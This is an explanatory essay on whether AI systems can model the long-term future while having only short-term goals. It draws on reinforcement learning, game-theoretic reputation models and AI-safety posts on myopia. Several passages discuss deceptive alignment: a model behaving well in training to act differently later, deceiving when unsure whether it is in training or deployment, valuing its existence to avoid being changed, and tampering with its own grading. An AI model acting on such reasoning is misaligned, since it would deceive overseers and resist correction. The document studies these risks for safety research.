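# Short-term goals in systems that model the long-term future

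## How far a system looks ahead and how far its goals reach

A system that predicts and chooses has two horizons. Its world-model horizon is how far into the future it makes predictions. Its objective horizon is how far into the future its choices are meant to improve outcomes. In people the two are usually similar, since someone who spends the day thinking about 2050 tends to care how 2050 turns out. But they can differ, as when an actuary prices a life-insurance policy using death rates sixty years out and may want only this month's salary from the work.

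AI safety researchers are interested in the gap between how far a system looks ahead and how far its goals reach because long-term goals can create risks. A goal that runs for years gives a system reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown, and behave well now in order to act differently later. A goal that ends with the present answer seems to give it far fewer such reasons. Many useful tasks need foresight, however, so an attractive design would model the long-term future while having only short-term goals. Whether this is possible depends on whether the two horizons can stay separate in a capable system, and whether a system that models other agents, whose goals may run for decades, can adopt one of those goals as its own.

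### Agents, rewards and world models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. An agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect. At each step, the agent observes some information about the environment's state and acts. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures success at the task. A policy is the rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An episode is one self-contained run of the task, such as a single game of chess, after which the environment resets.

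*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses separate functions for prediction and goals. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function, which contains the goal, scores states and actions against the task. A world model belongs with the transition function. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

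Language models learn about the world in a different way. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and usually apply reinforcement learning after that. Zhu points out that learning to predict text can teach a network a good deal about events, actions and their consequences because text is full of them, even though next-token prediction wasn't designed for that purpose.

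### What the discount factor changes

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is a discounted sum of expected rewards:

E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + … ]

R₁ is the reward that follows the present action, R₂ is the one after that, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. A reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.1 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, every term after R₁ vanishes, and the agent has a myopic objective, one that counts only the current step.

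The transition probabilities also enter this formula, inside the average, because they determine which rewards are likely to arrive, but γ doesn't change them. If an agent can forecast its environment 500 steps ahead and its γ is set to 0, the forecast remains just as good but stops affecting the agent's choices, except where it helps predict R₁. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this separation explicit. The environment in their proofs has states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward function or discount factor, so what a world model has to capture is defined without specifying any preferences.

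That point applies to the formalism, but a trained neural network has no separate setting for γ. Its knowledge of the world and its goals are stored in the same weights, so how far it looks ahead might influence how far its goals reach, or the reverse.

In one direction it does. Richens and colleagues consider agents that can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They prove that from the choices of any such agent an outsider can reconstruct each transition probability P with an error no larger than

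√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent acts optimally on sequences of 51 sub-goals, its choices can be used to estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. With 5,001 sub-goals, the margin shrinks to 0.01. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to be competent at long goals, however it was trained. The original proof assumes that the agent observes its environment in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and also shows that agents competent at a smaller range of goals contain enough information to rebuild the model.

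Richens and colleagues prove that when goals must be reached immediately after the first action, an optimal agent's choices place no limit on what the transition probabilities might be. Such an agent can do its job perfectly without a world model, though it may still have one. A system with a long-term objective needs a model that looks far ahead. If a system with a short-term objective also has one, the reason must lie in its task.

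### Why predicting the next choice can take a model of the next decade

A system that cares only about immediate reward may still need to model the long-term future to predict other agents. Suppose an investor must pick between A, which pays 1 now, and B, which pays nothing now and 3 next year. If the investor's yearly discount factor is β, A is worth 1 to the investor and B is worth 3β, so the investor picks B when β exceeds 1/3. Now add a predictor with a discount factor of 0, whose only reward is a point, received at once, for guessing the investor's next pick correctly. If it modeled only today's payments, it would always guess A and lose the point on every investor with β above 1/3. To predict those investors correctly, it has to represent next year's payment and how heavily the investor weighs it.

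If B instead pays its 3 in ten years, the investor picks B only when β¹⁰ exceeds 1/3, which requires a β of about 0.9 or more. The predictor still earns its point today, but its model must now cover ten years.

A simpler way for a predictor to score well is to notice that most investors pick B and always guess B. This works until the terms change. An investor with a β of 0.9 prefers 3 next year to 1 now, but prefers 1 now to 1.05 next year, because 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1. A predictor that has only learned to guess B will get the second choice wrong. Economists study people using very similar choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes forced choices between rewards of different size and delay as the standard instrument, because they isolate preference from factors such as effort and attention. It describes discount functions as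 a common model of how people answer.

The two horizons give four combinations:

| | Short objective | Long objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Short model** | A thermostat that turns on the heating when the room falls below 19 °C | A standing order that pays a fixed sum into a pension every month |
| **Long model** | A predictor that earns a point today for guessing the investor's pick | A pension fund that projects forty years of payments and invests to meet them |

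A standing order that pays into a pension scheme is an unusual case because it serves an outcome decades away without forecasting anything. It does so only because someone with foresight set it up, and it will keep paying even if the scheme collapses. A system that could pursue many different long-term goals would need its own model of the future.

Language models are under the same pressure as the investor's predictor. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) gives the example of chess, where finding the best next move probably requires working out the opponent's replies several moves deep, so training a model to predict good moves pushes it to do the same. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) makes a more general argument about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Two situations may give identical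 odds for the next token and still differ in what comes later. That difference will eventually affect the odds for some next token, and a network that had discarded it would then predict worse. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), studies networks trained on text from simple random processes that emit symbols while moving among hidden states. Inside these networks, the probabilities over hidden states appear as points in a regular geometric figure, and those probabilities determine the odds for the entire future sequence.

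The argument from prediction shows why a network's world-model horizon will often be longer than its training task suggests, but it does not guarantee this, so the horizon of a particular network has to be measured. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some data, a next-token predictor's final internal summary can leave out information that matters for the rest of the sequence. A network can also carry information about the future without planning for it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes, which read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to look for the final answer while models were still reasoning in writing towards it. Early on, the probes found a rough hint of the answer on some tasks, which the paper attributes to pattern-matching. Precise information appeared only near the end.

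### Myopic training and myopic cognition

The objective horizon is harder to determine because developers choose what training rewards but do not directly choose what the trained network pursues. Myopic training rewards only the current step, while a trained system has myopic cognition if its choices serve only the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent internally tries to maximise. It says that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but is not enough to guarantee it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

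One reason for the gap is that different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. A day labourer who works hard every day may want the day's wage or a promotion next year, and the attendance record would be the same either way. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) raises this possibility for networks that develop their own optimising process, which could give short-sighted answers on every training example while holding less short-sighted values. Some researchers go further and expect any good enough long-term reasoner to acquire long-term goals.

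Another reason is that training which appears to be one-step may also reward computation that helps with later steps. In a transformer, the computation at each position in a text can draw on the computation at earlier positions, so training adjusts the earlier computation partly for its usefulness later on. janus cites evidence that a model reading "The Eiffel Tower" immediately retrieves facts such as the tower's location, though these don't help it predict the next word, which is almost certainly "is". On this account, a network will be somewhat less accurate on the next token so that it can be more accurate on later ones. Readers replied that this tradeoff arises only because capacity is limited, and that a network with unlimited capacity could predict both as well as possible. That seems right, but every real network has limited capacity.

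Blocking the training signal from flowing back to earlier positions cuts the connection. janus reports informal experiments on four ordinary transformers and four altered in this way, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The alteration did little harm in the smallest models and more in larger ones. The experiments were preliminary and janus gives no figures, so they are at most a hint that a strict limit on the training signal does more harm as models grow.

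An overseer who gives a one-step reward can still look far ahead, rewarding an action today for the good it is likely to do later.

### What people have meant by myopia

The term "myopia" entered AI safety in 2019, when Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it is given. Hubinger hoped this would prevent deception, because a system that hides its real goals during training cooperates in order to gain later, and a myopic agent does not consider later gains. He suggested enforcing this limit with a "stop gradient", a term from neural-network training for a barrier that blocks corrections, so that the agent would not optimise anything outside the question. A month later Demski grouped myopia and stop-gradients with a third idea, "directionality", which means that a good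 predictor resolves a mismatch between its beliefs and the world by changing only its beliefs.

These ideas overlap, but they restrict different things. A discount factor of 0 restricts time, so *Open Problems with Myopia* describes "time-limited" myopia as one member of a larger class. Directionality restricts causal paths. A predictor may reduce its error by improving its forecast but not by making the world easier to forecast, however soon the benefit would come. Hubinger's single question restricts subject matter. A chess program whose goal concerns only the board could plan eighty moves ahead without having any goal beyond the game.

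Limiting a system's time horizon does not limit the causal paths it can use to reach its goal. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Demski imagined a system with a horizon of one second and pointed out that it would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that served its goal in the remaining half second.

In everyday usage, people also use "myopia" without distinguishing a system's model from its objective. LessWrong's *Myopia*, an index page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines the word as short-sightedness in both planning and decision-making. janus distinguishes failing to think about the future from placing no value on it. The investor's predictor models the future, but its objective places no value on it. In what follows, a myopic objective is one limited only in time, to the current step, answer or episode.

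### When a modelled goal becomes the system's own

The predictor represents the investor's wish to be richer next year and labels it as the investor's. Goal leakage occurs when a goal that a system represents as belonging to another agent comes to govern the system's own outputs. Suppose the predictor announces probabilities and is scored for accuracy, and its model includes the fact that the investor reads the announcement before choosing. The true chance of B is 60 per cent, even allowing for any influence the announcement has. If the predictor announces 90 per cent because B would leave the investor richer, the investor's goal has leaked, and the predictor accepts a lower expected score today to increase the investor's wealth next year.

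A commenter on *Partial Agency* sketched how a system's goal might shift from one concept to another. In the sketch, a world model contains many concepts, and a flag marks one of them, "accurate answers", as the goal. As the model improves, it gains a concept of the place in computer memory that stores the correct answer. The two concepts always agree, so the system links them, and the flag may spread to the newer concept or move to it entirely. The commenter was worried about a system that tampers with its own grading, and the flag greatly simplifies whatever real networks contain. Still, the sketch suggests when a modelled agent's goal might become the system's own. The investor's wealth and the predictor's score have no regular connection. If a system's own reward rose in training whenever the modelled agent did well, the two goals would be much easier to confuse, and an observer would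 find it much harder to tell which one the system was pursuing.

Far-sighted output is not enough to show that a system has long-term goals. A system that predicts a power-hungry character will write power-hungry plans, but janus observes that these plans are meant to gain power for the character, not for the system simulating it. A reader commenting on *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* regards this as a central obstacle to testing language models for long-term aims, and suggests looking for a behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. This is a good suggestion because a simulation should stop once the prompt no longer calls for the character.

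Asking the model the investor's question doesn't help much either. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. For most models, the probability of choosing to wait did not vary with the delay and the premium in the orderly way that a discount factor implies. It is hard to show that a model has absorbed someone's time preference when its own answers don't fit any consistent preference.

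It would be more telling if a system gave up score on its own task in a way the modelled agent would want, because accuracy couldn't explain that choice. Errors also lower the score, but they shouldn't consistently favour what the modelled agent wants. Experimenters could then change the modelled agent's goal and see whether the sacrifice changes too. If it doesn't, the long-term goal probably came from somewhere else, such as the system's own training rewards, which is a different but also serious problem.

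The most direct evidence would come from steering, which means altering a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a probe finds where the network represents how much the investor values next year's payment. Increasing that value should change the network's guesses about the investor and, in a system without leakage, nothing else. If it also changes the network's own choices in tasks with no investor, the network is acting on a preference it had represented as the investor's.

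## Customers who buy once from a firm that plans for years

Game theorists have long studied encounters between someone who plans for years and someone who cares only about today. In a repeated game, players face the same situation, called the stage game, round after round. A long-run player takes part in every round and cares about all of them, while a short-run player plays one round, cares only about that round, and is then replaced by another. A restaurant on a tourist street is roughly a long-run player, and its diners are roughly short-run players. Each diner has a myopic objective, but wanting a good dinner tonight may be reason enough to think about the restaurant's plans for next year.

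### The product-choice game

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) sets out the standard example, in which a firm chooses between high and low effort while a customer chooses between a premium and a basic product. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Each cell below gives the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
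| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort lowers the firm's payoff by 1 whatever the customer buys, so in a single round the firm slacks. If the customer expects high effort with probability p, premium is worth 3p on average and basic is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so premium is the better buy when p is above 1/2. A customer who knows the firm will slack therefore buys basic, and each side gets 1. This is the round's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Both sides would prefer high effort and a premium purchase, but the firm can't show its effort before the customer chooses.

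Now let the firm face an endless line of customers, each of whom knows what happened in every earlier round. The firm discounts later profits by a factor δ per round. Game theorists multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that a payoff of 2 in every round counts as 2 overall. Suppose everyone follows a trigger strategy: the firm works hard and customers buy premium for as long as this has always happened, and after any lapse the firm slacks and customers buy basic for ever. A firm that keeps working gets 2. A firm that slacks today gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to

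3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ

That is no better than 2 if δ is at least 1/2, so a firm with that much patience keeps its effort high.

### What a one-time customer has to work out

Today's customer gets nothing from later rounds, but the right purchase still depends on how much the firm values later sales. Under the trigger strategy, the customer should buy premium if the firm's δ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4, even though today's payoffs are the same in both cases.

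The firm works hard because it expects future customers to turn away after a lapse. Today's customer therefore has to consider both the firm's patience and how people who haven't yet arrived will react to what happens today. A trader who plans to sell a thirty-year bond tomorrow has a similar problem. In both cases, the world-model horizon has to be much longer than the objective horizon.

A customer who buys premium wherever past effort was high will choose wrongly when circumstances change, like the predictor that always guessed B. On its last day before closing for good, the firm has no later sales to protect, so it makes little effort, and a customer who trusted its perfect record gets 0 instead of 1.

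The customer predicts the firm's effort from its desire for profit but never gives up any payoff to serve that desire, so there is no goal leakage. But the game can't explain why, because game theorists fix each player's payoffs before play begins.

### The chain-store paradox

The trigger strategy is only one of many equilibria. When δ is at least 1/2, equilibria without randomising can give the firm any payoff from 1 to 2, and in one of them it slacks for ever while customers buy basic. A good record doesn't help to choose between them, because after a thousand rounds of high effort the remaining game is identical to the original. As Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, the standard theory therefore gives customers no more reason to expect high effort than they had on the first day. It leaves out the everyday idea that a firm earns a reputation by behaving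 well.

Reinhard Selten found the same gap in 1978 in a puzzle about a chain store. In the version that Wolitzky (2024) teaches in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, the store faces one potential rival after another, each in a different market. A rival that stays out gets 0 and leaves the store with a profit greater than 1. If the rival enters, the store can fight, which loses each of them 1, or accommodate, which gives the store 0 and the rival a profit.

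In the last market the store has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates, and the last rival enters. Fighting in the second-to-last market can't change that, so the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so every rival enters. Wolitzky asks what rival 101 out of 1,000 should do after watching the store fight the first 100. Under the theory, rival 101 should still enter, even though the prediction that the store would accommodate has failed 100 times in a row.

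In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, addressed this problem by assuming that rivals see a small probability that the store is a "tough" type that always fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because fighting makes it look tough. In equilibrium, rivals stay out until a final stretch of markets, whose length depends on that initial probability, not the total number of markets. With enough markets, the store earns close to its full profit on average.

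### How a small doubt protects the firm

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that, despite appearances, this solution mostly doesn't depend on choosing exactly the right odd type when a patient player faces short-run opponents. Their argument can be shown briefly in the product-choice game.

Suppose customers assign probability 0.01 to the firm being a type that always works hard, perhaps because its technology allows nothing else. Otherwise it is a normal firm with the payoffs in the table. Suppose also that the normal firm imitates the hard-working type in every round.

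A customer buys basic only when expecting high effort with probability 1/2 or less. When high effort follows, Bayes's rule gives the new probability of the hard-working type:

new probability = old probability / probability that customers gave to high effort

Dividing by 1/2 or less at least doubles the probability. Six doublings raise it from 0.01 to at least 0.64, and it never falls while the firm keeps exerting high effort. Customers then expect high effort with probability of at least 0.64, whatever they think a normal firm would do, so they buy premium. The firm therefore makes at most six basic sales. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general limit as the logarithm of the initial probability divided by the logarithm of the customers' threshold, or 6.6 in this case.

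In the worst case all six come first. The firm earns 0 from each and 2 from every round afterwards, so with a discount factor of 0.95 its payoff is at least

2 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 1.47

The firm can always choose to do this, so it earns at least that much in every equilibrium. This rules out the equilibrium in which it slacks forever and earns 1.

The guarantee depends on the firm's patience as well as on customers' doubt. At a discount factor of 0.99, it rises to 1.88. If customers give the hard-working type only a one-in-a-million chance, they can be wrong 19 times. The guarantee is then still 1.65 at a discount factor of 0.99, but about 0.75 at 0.95, which is useless because a firm that always slacks gets at least 1 anyway. These figures are worst cases. Mailath shows that if customers consider only these two types, every equilibrium without randomising gives the firm at least 2δ, or 1.9 at a discount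 factor of 0.95. In such an equilibrium, a normal firm slacks for certain in the first round where customers expect it to, so hard work in that round convinces them that the firm is the hard-working type.

Wolitzky stresses that a long record convinces customers that the firm will work hard, but they need not conclude that it is the type that always does. Under the trigger strategy, for example, a normal firm works hard too, so customers can't use a clean record to tell the two types apart. The argument also holds if customers suspect other types, such as a firm that works hard until some date and slacks afterward, as long as they give some probability to the type that always works hard. Suspecting only that the firm might be a habitual slacker is not enough.

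### What patience cannot buy

The reputation argument relies on customers doing what is best for them today. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) worked out which outcomes this allows when everyone knows the long-run player's type. In every equilibrium, each short-run player makes a best reply to what the others are expected to do in that round, and no promise about the future can change this.

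In a prisoners' dilemma where both sides move at once, the short-run player always cheats, because cheating gives it a better result in that round. The long-run player therefore cheats too, however patient it is. If the short-run player moves first and the long-run player responds, they can cooperate, because the long-run player can punish cheating within the same round.

The same rule protects the long-run player, because one-time opponents won't punish anyone if doing so leaves them worse off. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, the short-run player has an action that would make the long-run player lose 2, whatever the long-run player did. That action is always a bad choice for the short-run player too, so no short-run player uses it, and the long-run player can count on at least 0. In the product-choice game, the firm can count on at least 1.

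There is also a limit to how much the firm can earn on average. It would do best by working hard at random, slightly more than half the time. Customers would still prefer premium, and the firm would average nearly 2.5 instead of 2. If the firm chose its effort by tossing a coin that customers could inspect, a patient firm could come close to this average. If customers see only the effort, the firm can slack whenever it likes and attribute this to the coin. A firm that is willing to toss the coin honestly must be equally content with either result, so every round of slacking must reduce its later earnings. It then earns no more than it would have by working hard throughout, which is at most 2 on average. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that greater patience never raises this limit as long as the firm discounts the future at all.

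Customers' doubt about the firm's type raises it. If they think the firm might be a type that tosses such coins by nature, a sufficiently patient normal firm can get close to 2.5.

But customers can learn only from what they see. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. If customers start out expecting low effort, nobody buys, and the firm never gets a chance to show high effort. Its payoff can stay at 0 even though customers think it might be the hard-working type.

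The game may also end early. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that a player's action can end for good, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank defending it. Such a game may last fewer rounds than the number of surprises in Fudenberg and Levine's bound. A guarantee that starts after six customers is of little use to a firm that expects only three more.

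### Why reputations fade

We have assumed so far that customers see the firm's effort exactly. But diners, for example, usually judge a restaurant by the meal, and a careful cook sometimes serves a bad one. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when the evidence is noisy in this way, a player can't forever keep a reputation for behaviour that they would abandon once everyone knew the player's type. Always working hard in the product-choice game is an example of such behaviour.

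When the restaurant's reputation is strongest, after hundreds of good meals, diners put a bad one down to luck and keep ordering premium. The restaurant can then slack without losing much business, and sometimes does. Each lapse is hard to spot, but over enough rounds the proportion of bad meals makes diners almost certain that the restaurant is a normal firm.

A reputation can fade even when the firm is guaranteed a high payoff. Mailath and Samuelson explain that the guarantee covers the discounted payoff counted from the first round, while the fading may happen much later. With a discount factor of 0.95, rounds after the hundredth carry about 0.6 per cent of the total weight, so a reputation that lasts a hundred rounds is worth nearly as much to the firm as a permanent one.

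In their example, good results follow high effort two-thirds of the time and low effort one-third of the time. When everyone knows that the firm is normal, it always chooses low effort and earns 1. When customers have some doubt about this, a patient enough firm earns at least 1.75. Yet in some equilibria that give the firm this much, play almost certainly settles permanently into low effort and basic purchases. This barely reduces the firm's payoff, because it discounts those later rounds to almost nothing, but late customers buy only in those rounds.

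Real reputations often seem to last longer than this, and economists have looked for reasons customers might stay unsure what type of firm they face. One possibility, which Wolitzky reviews, is a small, constant chance that the firm's type changes, for example when new owners take over. Another is that customers have short memories. In a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, customers trust the seller more the longer it has gone without exploiting their trust. Once they no longer remember a lapse, the seller exploits them again, and the cycle restarts.

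*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) examines the same worry using the example of an online seller of refurbished phones, who usually knows which phones are poor. Admitting that a phone is poor gives up some profit today but preserves buyers' trust, while calling it "excellent" brings in more profit today but damages that trust. The paper studies whether incomplete feedback gives the seller a reason to build up trust and then exploit it.

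### Who gains from the firm's patience

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem is about the patient player's payoff and doesn't settle what customers get. In a single round of the product-choice game, a customer gets 1. If a firm worried about its reputation works hard every time, each customer gets 3. If the firm can build a reputation for working hard just over half the time, a customer who buys premium gets about 1.5 on average. That is still better than 1, but the firm has worked out the least effort that will keep people buying premium and supplies only that much.

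The chain store's rivals stay out of the market and get 0, whereas each would have made a profit by entering if the store were accommodating. Each rival makes the best choice given its beliefs, but the patient store has shaped those beliefs in a way that leaves the rivals worse off.

A long-run player's goal can therefore determine what short-run players do, even if they don't share it. The firm can get customers to buy what it wants by making that purchase their best choice today, even if they don't care about its profits next year.

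Customers can sometimes get more effort from a patient firm by becoming harder to satisfy. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) examines how often such a firm works hard, and considers a subsidy for customers who buy an intermediate product. The subsidy makes that product a better alternative to the high-end one, so customers need more confidence in the firm's effort before they will choose the high-end product. The firm therefore has to work hard more often to sell it.

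*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) shows that a longer memory can leave customers worse off. In its model, customers get their best possible payoff in every equilibrium when their memory is shorter than a certain cutoff. Above the cutoff, they get less in some equilibria. A single lapse by the firm stands out in a short record, and a customer who sees it may reasonably expect another and refuse to buy the premium product. In a long record the same lapse looks minor, so the customer buys anyway. Refusing might discipline the firm and benefit later customers, but a one-time customer has no reason to forgo the purchase for their sake.

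More far-sighted customers would be harder to influence. Wolitzky explains that Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee can fail when the other side is patient too, even if the firm is far more patient. A regular customer may suspect that the firm will work hard only until they start buying premium, and will then act against them. The firm's record of hard work while the customer was buying basic can't rule this out, so the customer may keep buying basic indefinitely. A one-time customer has no later rounds to worry about, so they buy premium if they are confident that the firm will work hard today.

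## A button that pays now and costs later

In the product-choice game, each customer is a different person. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a case in which the same kind of agent acts in every episode but cares only about the current one. In each episode, the agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in that episode and −10 in the next.

An agent that cared equally about both episodes would not press the button, because pressing it lowers the total reward by 9. An agent with a myopic objective should press it every time, since the penalty comes in an episode it doesn't care about.

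Pressing the button is the good result, because not pressing it represents deception during training, which also gives up reward now for a later gain. If an agent that cares only about the present might still not press it, a short objective horizon protects against deception less than it seems to.

Training episodes normally don't affect one another, so one reader objected that a penalty in the next episode makes little sense. Another commenter replied that the example is useful because it connects the episodes, which can reveal a system's concern for later episodes that would otherwise stay hidden.

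### When every episode reasons alike

An agent partway through the sequence might reason that its predecessor was nearly identical and faced the same button. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which would have reduced its own reward by 10. If every agent presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if none press. Superrationality means choosing as though everyone who reasons the same way will make the same choice. It gives the agent an argument for not pressing, even though the agent still wants reward only in its own episode.

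The superrational argument fails under causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause. By the time the present agent chooses, its predecessor has already acted. Pressing gets the present agent −9 instead of −10 if the predecessor pressed, and 1 instead of 0 if it didn't. Pressing is better by 1 either way, so an agent that follows this theory will press.

The argument works under evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what an agent should expect given that it has taken them. The agents needn't be perfect copies. Suppose an agent who presses should think it 60 per cent likely that its predecessor pressed, and an agent who refrains should think it 40 per cent likely. Pressing is then worth 1 − (0.6 × 10) = −5, and refraining is worth −(0.4 × 10) = −4. In general, refraining is better when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 10 percentage points.

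The first agent in the sequence has no predecessor and loses 1 point by refraining. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) makes this point with an AI that collects stamps and cares only about today's total. The first collector gains nothing from helping tomorrow's collector, but it may help anyway if it suspects it isn't the first. In the button case with perfect copies, a 10 per cent chance of having a predecessor is enough to make up for the lost point.

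A simpler kind of deal needs no unusual decision theory. If someone offers the collector stamps today on condition that it arranges payment for tomorrow, arranging the payment is the best way to get stamps today.

### Not knowing which episode this is

Now suppose that pressing gives −10 to every agent in an episode after the thousandth, and that the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it gives probability p to being in a late one, pressing is worth

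(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − 10) = 1 − 10p

The agent doesn't press the button once p exceeds 10 per cent. If it expects 2,000 episodes and has no idea which one it is in, p is one half and pressing is worth −4. It will then not press even in the third episode, where pressing would have carried no penalty. It would press there if it could see a reliable episode counter.

A causal agent makes this calculation too, so the argument needs only ordinary uncertainty. It does assume, though the post leaves this implicit, that a late agent's own press causes that agent's penalty. If only earlier presses hurt late agents, a late agent can't avoid the penalty by not pressing, and the case again depends on the agents' choices being correlated.

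The post gives a second example of uncertainty using a prisoner's dilemma between two agents, Alice and Bob. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The example adds a 50 per cent chance that the environment swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the payoff she would have got if she had done what Bob tried to do, and vice versa. Each cell below gives Alice's payoff first.

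| | No swapping | 50 per cent chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice cooperates, Bob defects** | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice defects, Bob cooperates** | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Both defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With swapping, if Bob cooperates, Alice gets 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is now dominant, meaning it is better whatever Bob does, though Alice cares no more about Bob than before. With these payoffs, any chance of a swap above one third makes cooperation dominant.

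The post itself lists −1, −1 for mutual defection. With those payoffs, Alice would get −1 against a defector whether she cooperated or defected, so the game without swapping wouldn't be a strict prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would still dominate once swapping was possible.

The post compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position in society they will occupy. Similarly, but more worryingly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may choose to deceive because the possible benefit outweighs the downside, even if it cares only about the present episode.

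### Deferring in order to exist

Another argument concerns an agent whose existence depends on its predecessor's prediction of what it would do. The agent has two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends the sequence of episodes. DEFERENCE gives it −1 and gives the previous episode's agent +10. The predecessor may have simulated the agent first and allowed it to exist only if the simulation pressed DEFERENCE. This may give the agent a reason to press DEFERENCE, even though STOP seems the obvious choice for an agent that knows it exists.

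This is a form of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor asks someone for 100 dollars because a coin landed tails. The predictor explains that on heads it would have paid out 10,000 dollars if it had predicted that the person would pay after tails. Paying after tails only loses money, but a person choosing a policy before the toss would choose to pay. Updateless decision theory recommends following the policy an agent would have chosen at the outset, so it recommends paying, and it can recommend DEFERENCE for the same reason.

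A causal agent that is sure it is real presses STOP, because nothing it does now can undo its existence. If it thinks it might be simulated, it faces ordinary uncertainty about where it is. But a simulated agent that wants reward only in its own episode gains nothing from letting a later agent exist, so the argument works only for an agent that values existing.

Under the stated payoffs, existing isn't obviously worth much either. An agent that defers ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never existing, unless its successor also defers and gives it 10. If it expects such a successor, it has a clear reason not to press STOP, which would end the sequence before the successor could give it the 10. For an agent that wants only present reward, this seems the weakest argument for refraining.

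The post suggests why a trained model might value its existence. Training adjusts a model's weights when it performs badly, so a model that fails to deceive might be changed a lot. A model might also value being deployed, which could bring vast benefits even if it is unlikely.

### A present goal of not pressing

All these arguments assume that the agent wants the reward. An agent could instead have the goal "do not press the button" and pursue it only in the present episode. It would refrain every time without considering later episodes, doubting where it is, or using an unusual decision theory.

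The post points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic isn't enough to predict how it will behave. A more realistic example is the goal of doing well at stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. A system could pursue this goal one step at a time, perform perfectly in training, and still be unsafe. The post describes this as unlikely in practice, because the goal seems more complicated than most training objectives and small improvements in performance probably wouldn't lead to it.

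### A deliberately limited decision theory

Superrationality and counterfactual mugging depend on how the agent reasons, so one response is to build an agent that reasons differently, using what *Open Problems with Myopia* calls "dumb decision theory". The agent would defect against copies of itself, refuse counterfactual muggings, and try to cheat on acausal trades, which are deals with agents it can't interact with. It would always think it knew who it was, and it would never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one.

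Causal decision theory already meets many of these requirements. It doesn't reliably handle uncertainty about location, because a causal agent can calculate 1 − 10p too. According to the post, it also fails the final requirement. Causal agents do worse on many problems of this kind, so one that foresaw such problems would rewrite itself to accept the deals. This seems less serious for a causal agent with a myopic objective, which would have reason to rewrite itself only if the change benefited it within the current episode. LCDT, a later proposal, goes further by having the agent ignore its effects on other agents.

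The post mentions a design by Michael Cohen and colleagues as a way to deal with uncertainty about location. In this design, an agent plans using only its most likely model of the world. An agent that saw a 15 per cent chance of being in a late episode would ignore that possibility and press the button, but at 60 per cent it would treat the possibility as certain and not press. A commenter made the same objection about an agent that thinks it is probably in a simulation.

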